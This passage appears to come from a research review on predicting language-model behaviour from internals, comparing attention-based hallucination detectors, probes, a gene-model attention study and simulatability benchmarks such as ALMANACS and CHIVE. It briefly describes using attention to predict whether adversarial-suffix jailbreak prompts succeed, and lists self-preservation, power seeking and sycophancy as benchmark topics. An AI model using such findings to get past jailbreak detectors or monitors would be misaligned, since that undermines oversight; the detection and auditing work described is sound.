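Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its output and with probes trained directly to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They tested each method on familiar prompts and on prompts altered in ways that should not affect the answer. Each test set was half correct answers and half wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs for one altered version of each task and, for confidence, reports the best of several measures.

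| Task and alteration | Output confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Countries, all examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
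| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent. Simulation also predicted errors better than one confidence measure when the task was harder for the model. With example cities from Vietnam, the model named the right country 89% of the time, and the confidence measure predicted its errors slightly better than simulation did (0.903 against 0.893). With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the confidence measure scored 0.693 against simulation's 0.918.

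Some of simulation's advantage may come from the method rather than the causal variable, since simulation reruns the model many times and uses knowledge of how the task works. Comparing probes of the same type trained at different places in the network better shows what the causal variable contributes. For exam questions and Harry Potter, the causal variable is located at the last prompt token, so only the other three tasks are informative. Across those tasks' six altered settings, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.81 and the probe on the last token averaged 0.70.

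This difference was harder to see on familiar data, where both probes scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions. The causal probe also did not always score higher on altered data. When Huang and colleagues reworded the names task, the causal probe scored 0.665, while a probe on features outside the causal variable scored 0.749.

Some representations in earlier layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted errors poorly, so a strong causal effect doesn't guarantee good prediction. The researchers suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If so, their quality would be the same in both cases and couldn't be used to tell successes from failures.

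### How far the results conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Taken as a general rule, this conflicts with the question-formation results, where heads with almost no causal effect still helped predict which rule a model followed. The evidence from the five language tasks supports the narrower claim that causal features tend to be more dependable than others when the inputs change.

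Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are wrong, using vectors in the residual stream and no attention patterns. Their predictors can use vectors recorded while the model processes the unusual input. Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models has learned, and their detector uses only familiar inputs.

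Neither study tests whether attention patterns that cause a behaviour keep predicting it across more changes in training than by-products do. The hierarchical head's AUROC of 0.73 on held-out settings combines sign-matching and violation-detecting heads. If by-products are less reliable predictors when the settings change, sign-matching heads should lose more of their predictive value than violation-detecting heads. The existing parenthesis models are probably too few to test this, because only 15 have a violation-detecting head on familiar strings.

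## Predicting individual outcomes from one trained model's attention

Every answer from a single trained model shares the same training settings, so an attention-based detector of wrong answers has to improve on other signals that vary between answers. The main ones are the answer's length, the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and the model's hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream).

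Most research of this kind is about detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by a supplied source. The detectors usually analyze attention after the model has written its answer, so they classify finished text rather than predict what the model will write.

### Attention to the source text

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked for unsupported statements by measuring how much a model attends to the source as it writes. For each head, they took the average attention weight on the tokens of the source and the average weight on the tokens that the model had already written:

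lookback ratio = source average / (source average + written average)

Suppose a model has written 20 tokens of a summary of a 100-token article, and an attention head gives 60% of its attention to the article and 40% to the summary. The average attention per token is 0.006 for the article and 0.02 for the summary, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02), or about 0.23. Uniform attention gives a ratio of 0.5 regardless of the two lengths.

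Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads, each with one ratio per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a passage and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the source supported that passage. Their data were 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents. They used GPT-4o to label the unsupported passages, and its labels matched human judgements in 97% of a small sample.

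The table compares a classifier that uses the lookback ratios with one that uses the hidden states of layer 28. The last two columns give AUROCs for detectors fitted on one task and tested on the other.

| Passages | Signal | Questions | Summaries | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by GPT-4o | Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Marked by GPT-4o | Hidden states | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.847 |
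| Eight-token windows | Lookback ratios | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Eight-token windows | Hidden states | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

Testing on windows is more realistic because in practice nobody knows where an unsupported passage begins. In this test, the hidden states did much better on the familiar task and the lookback ratios did better on the new one, though neither did well.

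Some of the high scores may come from overlap between the fitting and test data. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) re-split the same data so that the two sets shared no text, which the original split had not ensured. Lookback ratios then scored 0.719 on questions and 0.744 on summaries, and the best hidden-state classifier scored 0.730 and 0.713. These figures are for single tokens, which are harder to classify than whole passages, so the new split is not the only reason for the drop.

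For some heads, a higher lookback ratio, meaning relatively more attention to the source, went with hallucination. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the text consistent with itself by attending to what the model has already written. When they applied a detector trained on question answering to summaries, the 100 most influential heads of both kinds gave an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.754 for the 100 heads that most strongly indicated support and 0.744 for the 100 that most strongly indicated hallucination.

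The main results do not compare lookback ratios with output probabilities or answer length, and they include no classifier that combines lookback ratios with hidden states. They show that attention can predict about as well as hidden states on some tests, but not how much adding attention to hidden states would improve prediction.

### What answer length reveals

Answer length takes almost no computation to measure and can help identify incorrect answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on three sets of factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found that incorrect answers tended to be longer. The length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a well-known detector that needs ten sampled answers to each question, scored 0.77 and 0.73.

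The same study found that how researchers label answers can inflate a detector's score. Many had counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, which penalises long answers even when they are correct. With these labels, perplexity (a measure of how low a probability a model assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral on one dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.584 when GPT-4o mini judged correctness instead.

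Attention features can vary with text length even when the model attends in the same way. An early detector called AttentionScore averages the logarithm of the attention that each token gives to itself. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the tenth token gives itself a weight of 1/10 and the hundredth a weight of 1/100. The average logarithm is then −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for a text of 100. If longer answers are more often wrong, the score will predict errors even if it adds no information beyond a word count.

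Response length and error can be closely related. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined RAGTruth, a collection of labelled responses based on supplied material. For one model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. AttentionScore's performance for this model rose with length, from 0.50 in the shortest fifth to 0.77 in the longest, but its performance for a second model showed no such trend.

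*HalluCXR* (2026) shows how to measure what other signals add to response length, although it does not use attention. It tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. A logistic regression using only response length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other grouping of the cases raised it to 0.858, a gain of 0.015. Length was useless for narrowly targeted questions (0.449), where all the responses were short. Comparing a detector with length therefore matters most where answers vary widely in length.

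### Detectors without the necessary comparisons

Attention sinks probably reveal little about differences between training runs, but they vary between inputs to the same model. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used this variation to detect wrong answers. They calculated the average attention that each token receives from its own position and all later ones, then used each head's highest averages as features in a logistic regression.

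The study tested the method on four language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of maths and factual questions. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, and it did best in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about 0.01. All the methods it was compared with also used attention, and several were mathematically related to sink scores. The study is therefore good evidence about which summary of attention works best, but it did not compare the method with output probabilities, answer length or hidden states.

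Text length is a serious concern for this method. The detector always uses the same number of scores, but their values can still indicate how long the text is. Under uniform attention, for example, the first token's sink score would be about 0.29 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 100.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on attention patterns instead of choosing an attention feature in advance. They treated each head's attention over 256 tokens as a picture, with one pixel per pair of tokens, and used 72 million of these pictures from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The image model learned by filling in missing parts of the pictures, and it compressed each one into 512 numbers.

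Katzy and colleagues used these numbers to sort each head's pictures into clusters of similar patterns. For each new piece of code, they gave a classifier built from decision trees one cluster label per head, between 720 and 1,920 in total. The classifier then predicted whether StarCoder2 had correctly filled a gap in the Java code.

Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifier was right between 55% and 70% of the time, depending on the task. It was most accurate at detecting whether StarCoder2 had ended a line correctly. It scored below 60% for variable names and text strings.

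Every input had the same length, so input length cannot explain these results. The study does not compare the classifier with predictions from hidden states or from the probability that StarCoder2 assigned to its own completion. That probability is a natural baseline because the model already calculates it. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 70% accuracy is better than what the probability alone would achieve.

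Katzy and colleagues also switched off the heads that most influenced the classifier. On the line-ending task, the model had originally got half of a set of 2,000 predictions wrong, and removing a few of these heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions. Accuracy could improve whether the removed heads had pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". As with the sign-matching heads in the parenthesis models, how well a head predicted outcomes did not show whether it helped the model. Removing too many heads destroyed performance completely.

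### Attention combined with hidden states

Frasca and colleagues made the broadest comparison between attention and hidden states. Their detector, CHARM, represents a text as a graph whose nodes are tokens. A link joins two tokens if, in any head, one directs more than 5% of its attention to the other. Each link carries the pair's attention weights from all heads. A graph neural network passes information along the links and produces a score for each token or for the whole answer. Hidden states can be added to the nodes.

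The tests covered two kinds of unsupported statement in text from Llama-2-7B-Chat and three kinds of wrong answer from Mistral 7B: facts about films, the meaning of pronouns in sentences that invite gender stereotypes, and maths. The table gives AUROCs obtained using the hidden states of layer 24.

| Data | Output probabilities | Hidden states | Attention | Attention and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
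| Questions about documents | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Films | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Pronouns | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Maths | 0.545 | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

On the last three datasets, the combined detector beat the hidden-state classifier by 0.012 to 0.031. On the first two, it did slightly worse than either signal alone. The two signals together contain at least as much information as either one, so the drop must come from the difficulty of learning from so many features. Frasca and colleagues suggest that the network fitted accidental patterns in the hidden states.

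The gains on the other datasets may not come from attention, because the combined detector is a neural network that uses every token, while the hidden-state classifier is a logistic regression that uses selected positions. An extra experiment on two of the datasets comes closer to a fair test, because it removed the links between tokens but kept a neural network that could use each token's features.

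Without the links, the AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on news summaries, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on maths (where the best version used hidden states from layer 32). CHARM therefore kept most of its advantage over the simple classifier on maths without information about which tokens attended to which. Attention between tokens mattered more for summaries, where the model has to draw on a source.

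Frasca and colleagues compared attention with output probabilities but did not combine the two, and their main results include no length baseline. CHARM's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar data. When they fitted it on questions and tested it on summaries, its AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.686 for lookback ratios and 0.634 for hidden states. When they fitted it on summaries and tested it on questions, it did best, but its AUROC was only 0.655.

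### Attention combined with output probabilities

A model's low confidence in its own words is the most obvious warning of an error, and several detectors either build on this signal or offer an alternative to it. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured how widely attention spreads across tokens and how this changes as a model works through a maths problem. Sudden increases in spread were associated with mistakes. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the measure's AUROC was up to 0.076 higher than that of detectors based on the model's output. A measure that outperforms output confidence on its own very likely provides information that confidence lacks. However, longer solutions have more chances for a sudden increase, so length could explain part of the advantage.

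The RAUQ detector uses output probabilities as well as attention. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) explains that, in a few heads, attention to the preceding token drops when the model is about to make an error. In each layer, RAUQ selects the head that attends most to the preceding token. It then combines the probability of each new token with the confidence carried over from the previous one, and the amount carried over depends on that head's attention. A setting, α, controls the mixture.

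*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports leading results for RAUQ on twelve datasets and nine language models, with less than 1% extra running time. When α is 1, the formula uses only the probabilities, not attention. Comparing RAUQ's scores at that setting and at the usual one would measure how much attention adds.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly this comparison. It trains a detector on the attention maps of several language models, then applies it to the output of a model not used in training. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04 on one hallucinated token. The detector therefore ignores the order of heads within a layer.

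Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the detector on five language models and tested it on a sixth, rotating until each of the six had been the test model. They scored individual tokens on the RAGTruth tasks. The table gives average AUROCs for versions of LEMON that received only output probabilities, only attention, or both.

| Test model | Probabilities | Attention | Both | Gain from adding attention |
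|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.647 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.102 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.755 | 0.084 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.014 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.619 | 0.634 | 0.648 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.663 | 0.033 |
| Average | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.694 | 0.049 |

Attention improved on the output probabilities for all six models, but by much more for the two Llama models than for the others. This is the clearest evidence from language models that attention adds to a signal that takes little compute. The baseline has to be strong, because a weak one exaggerates how much attention adds. LEMON scored 0.096 higher than the output probabilities used directly, without a neural network (0.598), but about half of that gain comes from using the probabilities better.

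The main results include no baseline for answer length or for a token's position in the answer. LEMON adds up information from earlier tokens, so it may detect a token's position, and hallucinations may be more common at some positions than at others. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LEMON with hidden-state classifiers only after moving those classifiers between models. The transferred classifiers' AUROC of 0.514 is unsurprising, because different models represent information in different coordinates. A developer with labelled examples from a model could train a hidden-state classifier on that model directly, and the study doesn't show whether attention would add anything to such a classifier.

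In another experiment, LEMON predicted whether an attack would succeed before the model had written anything. Each prompt contained a harmful request and a string of characters designed to make a model comply. There were no output probabilities to use yet, so LEMON relied on attention to the prompt. Its average AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.585 for a simple measure of how much the last token attended to the model's instructions. The main results include no baseline that used the wording of the request, although models may refuse some kinds of request much more readily than others.

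### A fuller test on models of gene activity

The most thorough test of whether attention adds predictive value comes from biology. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The main one, Geneformer, learned from about 30 million cells. It treats a cell roughly as a language model treats a text, with genes, ranked by activity, as the tokens. Some biologists have used strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

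Kendiukhov compared this attention with the results of knockdown experiments, in which biologists suppress one gene in living cells and measure which other genes become more or less active. For each pair of genes, the task was to predict whether suppressing the first would change the activity of the second. The data from K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells, covered 280 knockdowns with 1,999 possible responding genes each, or 559,720 pairs. The second gene responded in 2.8% of them.

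The simplest baseline used three statistics about the second gene: its average activity, its variance between cells, and how often its measured activity was zero. None of these depends on which gene the biologists suppressed. The table gives AUROCs for K562 cells and for RPE1 cells, which come from the retina.

| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
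| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the second gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change from adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

On its own, attention predicted the K562 results fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.704. The gene statistics gave a baseline AUROC of 0.895, and adding attention changed it by −0.0004 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0). A sample this large would almost certainly have revealed a gain of 0.005, and the baseline left room for improvement.

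Attention can predict well on its own and still add nothing to the gene statistics, because some genes respond to many knockdowns. If attention tends to be higher for pairs that include one of these genes, it will identify many of the right pairs without containing information about the specific relationship between the two genes. The gene statistics identify the same responsive genes more accurately. The configuration marker in the worked example of training settings failed for the same reason.

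### Harder splits, matching and ablation

In the main test, Kendiukhov fitted the predictors on some knockdowns and scored them on others, but the same responding genes appeared in both groups. This overlap could have favoured the gene statistics, because a predictor could learn which genes respond often. He repeated the test with new responding genes, and then with both new knockdowns and new responding genes. He also replaced logistic regression with decision trees to allow for interactions between attention and the gene statistics.

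Attention still added almost nothing. The largest improvement was 0.009 in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to performance on rare positive cases. That was less than 4% of the baseline's score and occurred only with decision trees on the hardest split.

Kendiukhov also matched each gene that responded with five that did not respond but had similar statistics. Attention alone had an AUROC of 0.609 on these matched genes. Adding attention to the gene statistics still produced no gain, so the 0.609 probably reflects small differences that the matching had not removed, rather than independent information. A direct comparison with and without attention is therefore still needed after matching.

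For the ablation tests, he ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention agreed with a database of known regulatory relationships. If the highest-ranked heads were responsible for the predictions, disabling them should have reduced attention's AUROC of 0.704. It was 0.703 with the top 20 disabled and 0.701 with the top 50 disabled, and neither change was significant. Disabling 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

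The ablations clearly changed Geneformer's internal vectors and outputs, so they were not simply too weak to matter. Replacing the attention of the top-ranked heads with uniform weights also had almost no effect on the AUROC. The heads that looked most like regulators were therefore not responsible for attention's modest success at the task.

### When attention beats the wrong baseline

The RPE1 results show how easily the choice of baseline can mislead. In these cells, the variance of the second gene alone had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.747 for attention and 0.658 for correlation. Adding attention to the three gene statistics improved their AUROC by just 0.0001 over more than 3.8 million pairs. Someone who compared attention only with correlation could reasonably have concluded that Geneformer had learned something about gene regulation that simple correlation misses.

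Kendiukhov concludes that attention did better than correlation because it was a better stand-in for the gene statistics. When he matched genes on those statistics, the two scores were almost equal (0.568 for attention and 0.561 for correlation). Binkowski and colleagues' comparison of attention-based detectors has the same weakness, because a detector could win just by reflecting answer length best.

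Kendiukhov acknowledges that he had no positive control, meaning a case where the tests recovered regulatory relationships already known to cause the experimental results. The tests also reduce the attention between two genes to a single score, whereas LEMON can learn from many heads at once. Richer attention features might add something this score misses.

The more important limit for predicting model behaviour is that the study uses attention to predict the result of a biological experiment, not Geneformer's own outputs. Attention could predict those outputs very well and still add nothing about what happens in a living cell. In a language model, attention is more directly connected to the outcome because it is part of the computation that produces the answer. The gene study is therefore only indirect evidence about detectors of language-model errors, but investigators could easily test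 those detectors in the same way, replacing the gene statistics with answer length, output probabilities and hidden states.

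## Whether explanations help an observer predict a model

An explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do, whereas a detector can use attention weights without anyone knowing what they mean. Researchers call this property of explanations simulatability. They measure it by asking an observer, who may be a person or another model, to predict a model's answers with and without the explanation, and they score the explanation by how much it improves the predictions.

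### What the comparison has to control

To show whether an explanation helps, the observer's predictions with and without it must be based on otherwise identical information. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations of how language models answer questions about a passage. The observer first saw a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and predicted the model's answer to the second question. It then predicted again with an explanation of the first answer added. If the observer had seen the first answer only with the explanation, either could have been the reason for an improvement.

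Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 84%, the normalised gain is 0.2, because the explanation removes a fifth of the observer's errors. A negative value means the explanation made the observer less accurate.

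An explanation can raise an observer's accuracy just by giving away the answer. For example, a system could highlight the first word of a film review when the model's verdict is positive and the second word when it is negative. An observer who noticed this could predict every verdict without knowing anything about how the model decides. The safest way to prevent this is to withhold explanations for the test inputs, so that only general lessons from earlier explanations can help.

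Observers can also predict a model's answers by doing the task themselves. If a model is right 95% of the time, anyone who answers correctly will match it 95% of the time. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested observers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from text classifiers, so that always answering correctly would score 50%. Language models that saw only the task description and the names of the categories still scored above 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Adding explanations usually improved their predictions only slightly.

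Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops observers from answering directly, but explanations can then leak the category names. Poché and colleagues tested a worthless explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method of the kind they compared it with.

Other controls test whether the content of an explanation matters. Researchers can compare the explanation with randomly chosen words, or give every method the same number of highlighted words, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They can also substitute an explanation from a different model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved the observer's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points and its predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore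 probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

### Students that imitate a teacher

The best result for attention comes from an experiment in which the observers were themselves neural networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained student models to reproduce a teacher model's verdicts on film reviews, including its mistakes. The teacher was a version of BERT with 93.5% accuracy. During training, some students also received explanations, which marked the 10% of words that a given method rated most important. No student received explanations during the test.

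Some students were trained with a penalty that pushed their attention towards the words the explanation marked. Others had the extra task of predicting which words it marked. The table shows the percentage of new reviews on which students agreed with the teacher. LIME scores words by fitting a simple model to the teacher's verdicts on altered texts, and integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. The "leaky" explanation marks the start of the text for positive verdicts and the next stretch for negative ones.

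| Explanation | BERT student, attention penalty, 2,000 reviews | BERT student, extra task, 4,000 reviews | LSTM student, extra task, 4,000 reviews | LSTM student, extra task, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Leaky | 88.3 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
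| Attention | 95.2 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention ranked first for every transformer student, with gains of 1.4 to 2.6 points. In the first column, it removed about 35% of the student's errors, while random words removed none. Attention-based explanations also did well with the extra task, even for an LSTM student that had no attention layer, which suggests that their advantage did not come only from the penalty on attention.

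Attention produced the largest gain, raising the LSTM's agreement by 7 points with 4,000 reviews. But random words raised it by 4.7 points and the leaky explanation by 6.3, so most of the gain may have come from having an extra task to learn.

Explanations also helped less when students had more examples. In a question-answering version, where the teacher produced a different kind of explanation, the gain was 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 with 4,000, and disappeared with 16,000. Someone who can run the teacher as often as they like may therefore have little need for its explanations.

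The results show that attention helped students imitate this teacher, but they do not show that it revealed anything specific to this teacher. Highlighting the words that carry a reviewer's opinion would help a student imitate any model that classifies film reviews well. The main experiments include no control with attention from another model, such as a copy of the teacher trained with a different seed. That control would separate information about the task from information about the teacher's particular training run.

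The ranking also differed from that of a standard faithfulness test, which removes the words an explanation marks as important or keeps only those words. LIME came first in that test but was among the least useful to students. Across all the methods, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.39.

Pruthi and colleagues also ran the experiment with people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's answers on 20 more, half of which the teacher had got wrong. Average accuracy was 69% for those shown attention, 68% for those shown LIME and 75% for those shown random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups of about ten people were too small to detect a modest benefit.

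*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) extended the method by having the student produce its own explanations and training it to bring them closer to the teacher's. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) also built on the method, inserting importance scores from a teacher translation model directly into a student's attention. For translation from German, French and Arabic into English, scores taken from the teacher's attention were again among the most useful.

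However, these scores depended on the finished translation, so letting the student use them while translating could leak information about the words it was supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is idealised and treat the results only as a ranking of methods. They also found that the most useful scores tended to be those that another transformer could most easily learn to reproduce. Attention may do well in such tests partly because it is already in a form that transformers can use.

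### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tests whether attention helps an observer that reads explanations as text. The benchmark has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, harmful requests, sycophancy, power seeking and self-preservation. It avoids questions with objectively correct answers, so that an observer cannot succeed just by knowing the subject.

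Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. Each template provides 500 training questions and 50 test questions. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so the observer has to predict how the model will react to new details.

The observer was GPT-4. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, along with the model's probability of answering "yes" to each. In the control condition it received nothing else. In the other conditions each training question came with an explanation:

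- a similar question that the model had answered differently
- the model's own written reasons
- the 25 tokens with the most attention in the last layer
- the 25 most important tokens according to integrated gradients

The observer never saw an explanation for the test question itself. Mills and colleagues scored the observer's forecasts by Kullback-Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect forecast. A forecast of 50% when the model's real probability is 70% scores about 0.08. The table gives averages over all topics for the two models tested.

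| Forecast | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average training answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression on the question's text | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, contrasting question | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

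Attention made no difference on average for either model. For Flan-Alpaca, it improved forecasts about who was at fault in personal disputes (from 0.11 to 0.08) but worsened those about sycophancy by the same amount (from 0.19 to 0.22).

GPT-4, the observer, could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues had it predict an artificial model with a simple formula, even a vague description of that formula improved its score from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better). Ten people also made predictions on a sample of the questions, and as with GPT-4, no explanation was clearly better than the control overall. The people did seem to benefit from highlighted words on questions about hiring decisions, but GPT-4 did not.

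A list of 25 tokens leaves out most of the information in attention, including the size of the weights, every layer but the last and the differences between heads. It also doesn't show whether a word favoured "yes" or "no". The null result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of presenting attention than against attention itself.

Hong and Roth's results suggest that the way an explanation is presented matters a great deal. They used a method that alters parts of a passage and measures how the answer changes, and did not test attention, partly because its faithfulness is disputed. Naming the most important word changed the observer's accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, while quoting the most important sentence improved it by 9.9 to 16.9. They also trained students on the same explanations. For highlighted words and sentences, the students' gains correlated weakly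 or negatively with the gains of an observer that read them. Attention could therefore help Pruthi's students without helping GPT-4 in ALMANACS.

Some explanations do improve observers' predictions in simulatability tests. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models to explain their answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had five other models predict the answers for similar cases. The models' own explanations produced normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

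### CHIVE and the strength of the transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a much harder test in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An investigating AI flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how the behaviour's rate changes in new responses. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

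In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

The observer reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as a true case if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false case if the change was at most 15. The false cases are plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing. The observer can't run the edited prompt, since that would reveal the answer.

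Some observers could also make five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations, the vectors inside the network. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about these vectors. A natural-language autoencoder describes a vector in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into a short list of labelled features. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

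| Observer | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. More requests, longer outputs and automatically optimised instructions did not help Opus either.

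The observers took the tools into account. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the rest.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they rarely connect a cause to its effect. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of those edits and 30% of the others. These clues alone had an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only forecast raised its AUROC by 0.001. Attention in the gene study was also predictive by itself but added almost nothing to a good baseline.

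None of the three tools reads attention weights, so CHIVE does not show whether attention would help. An attention-based explanation would have to improve on the baseline, an observer that already scores about 0.81 from the transcript alone. CHIVE's rules would allow attention weights, since reading them doesn't alter the model. The weights might supply some of the missing connection by showing which part of the prompt a head attended to when the behaviour occurred, though a large weight doesn't prove that this part had an effect.

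In a blog post on the work, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Their test is a stand-in, because anyone who can run the model could find the answers by trying the edits, whereas developers mostly use these tools on questions they can't check that way. Most of the behaviours are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Developers also often want to know what a model believed, rather than what it would have done with a different prompt.

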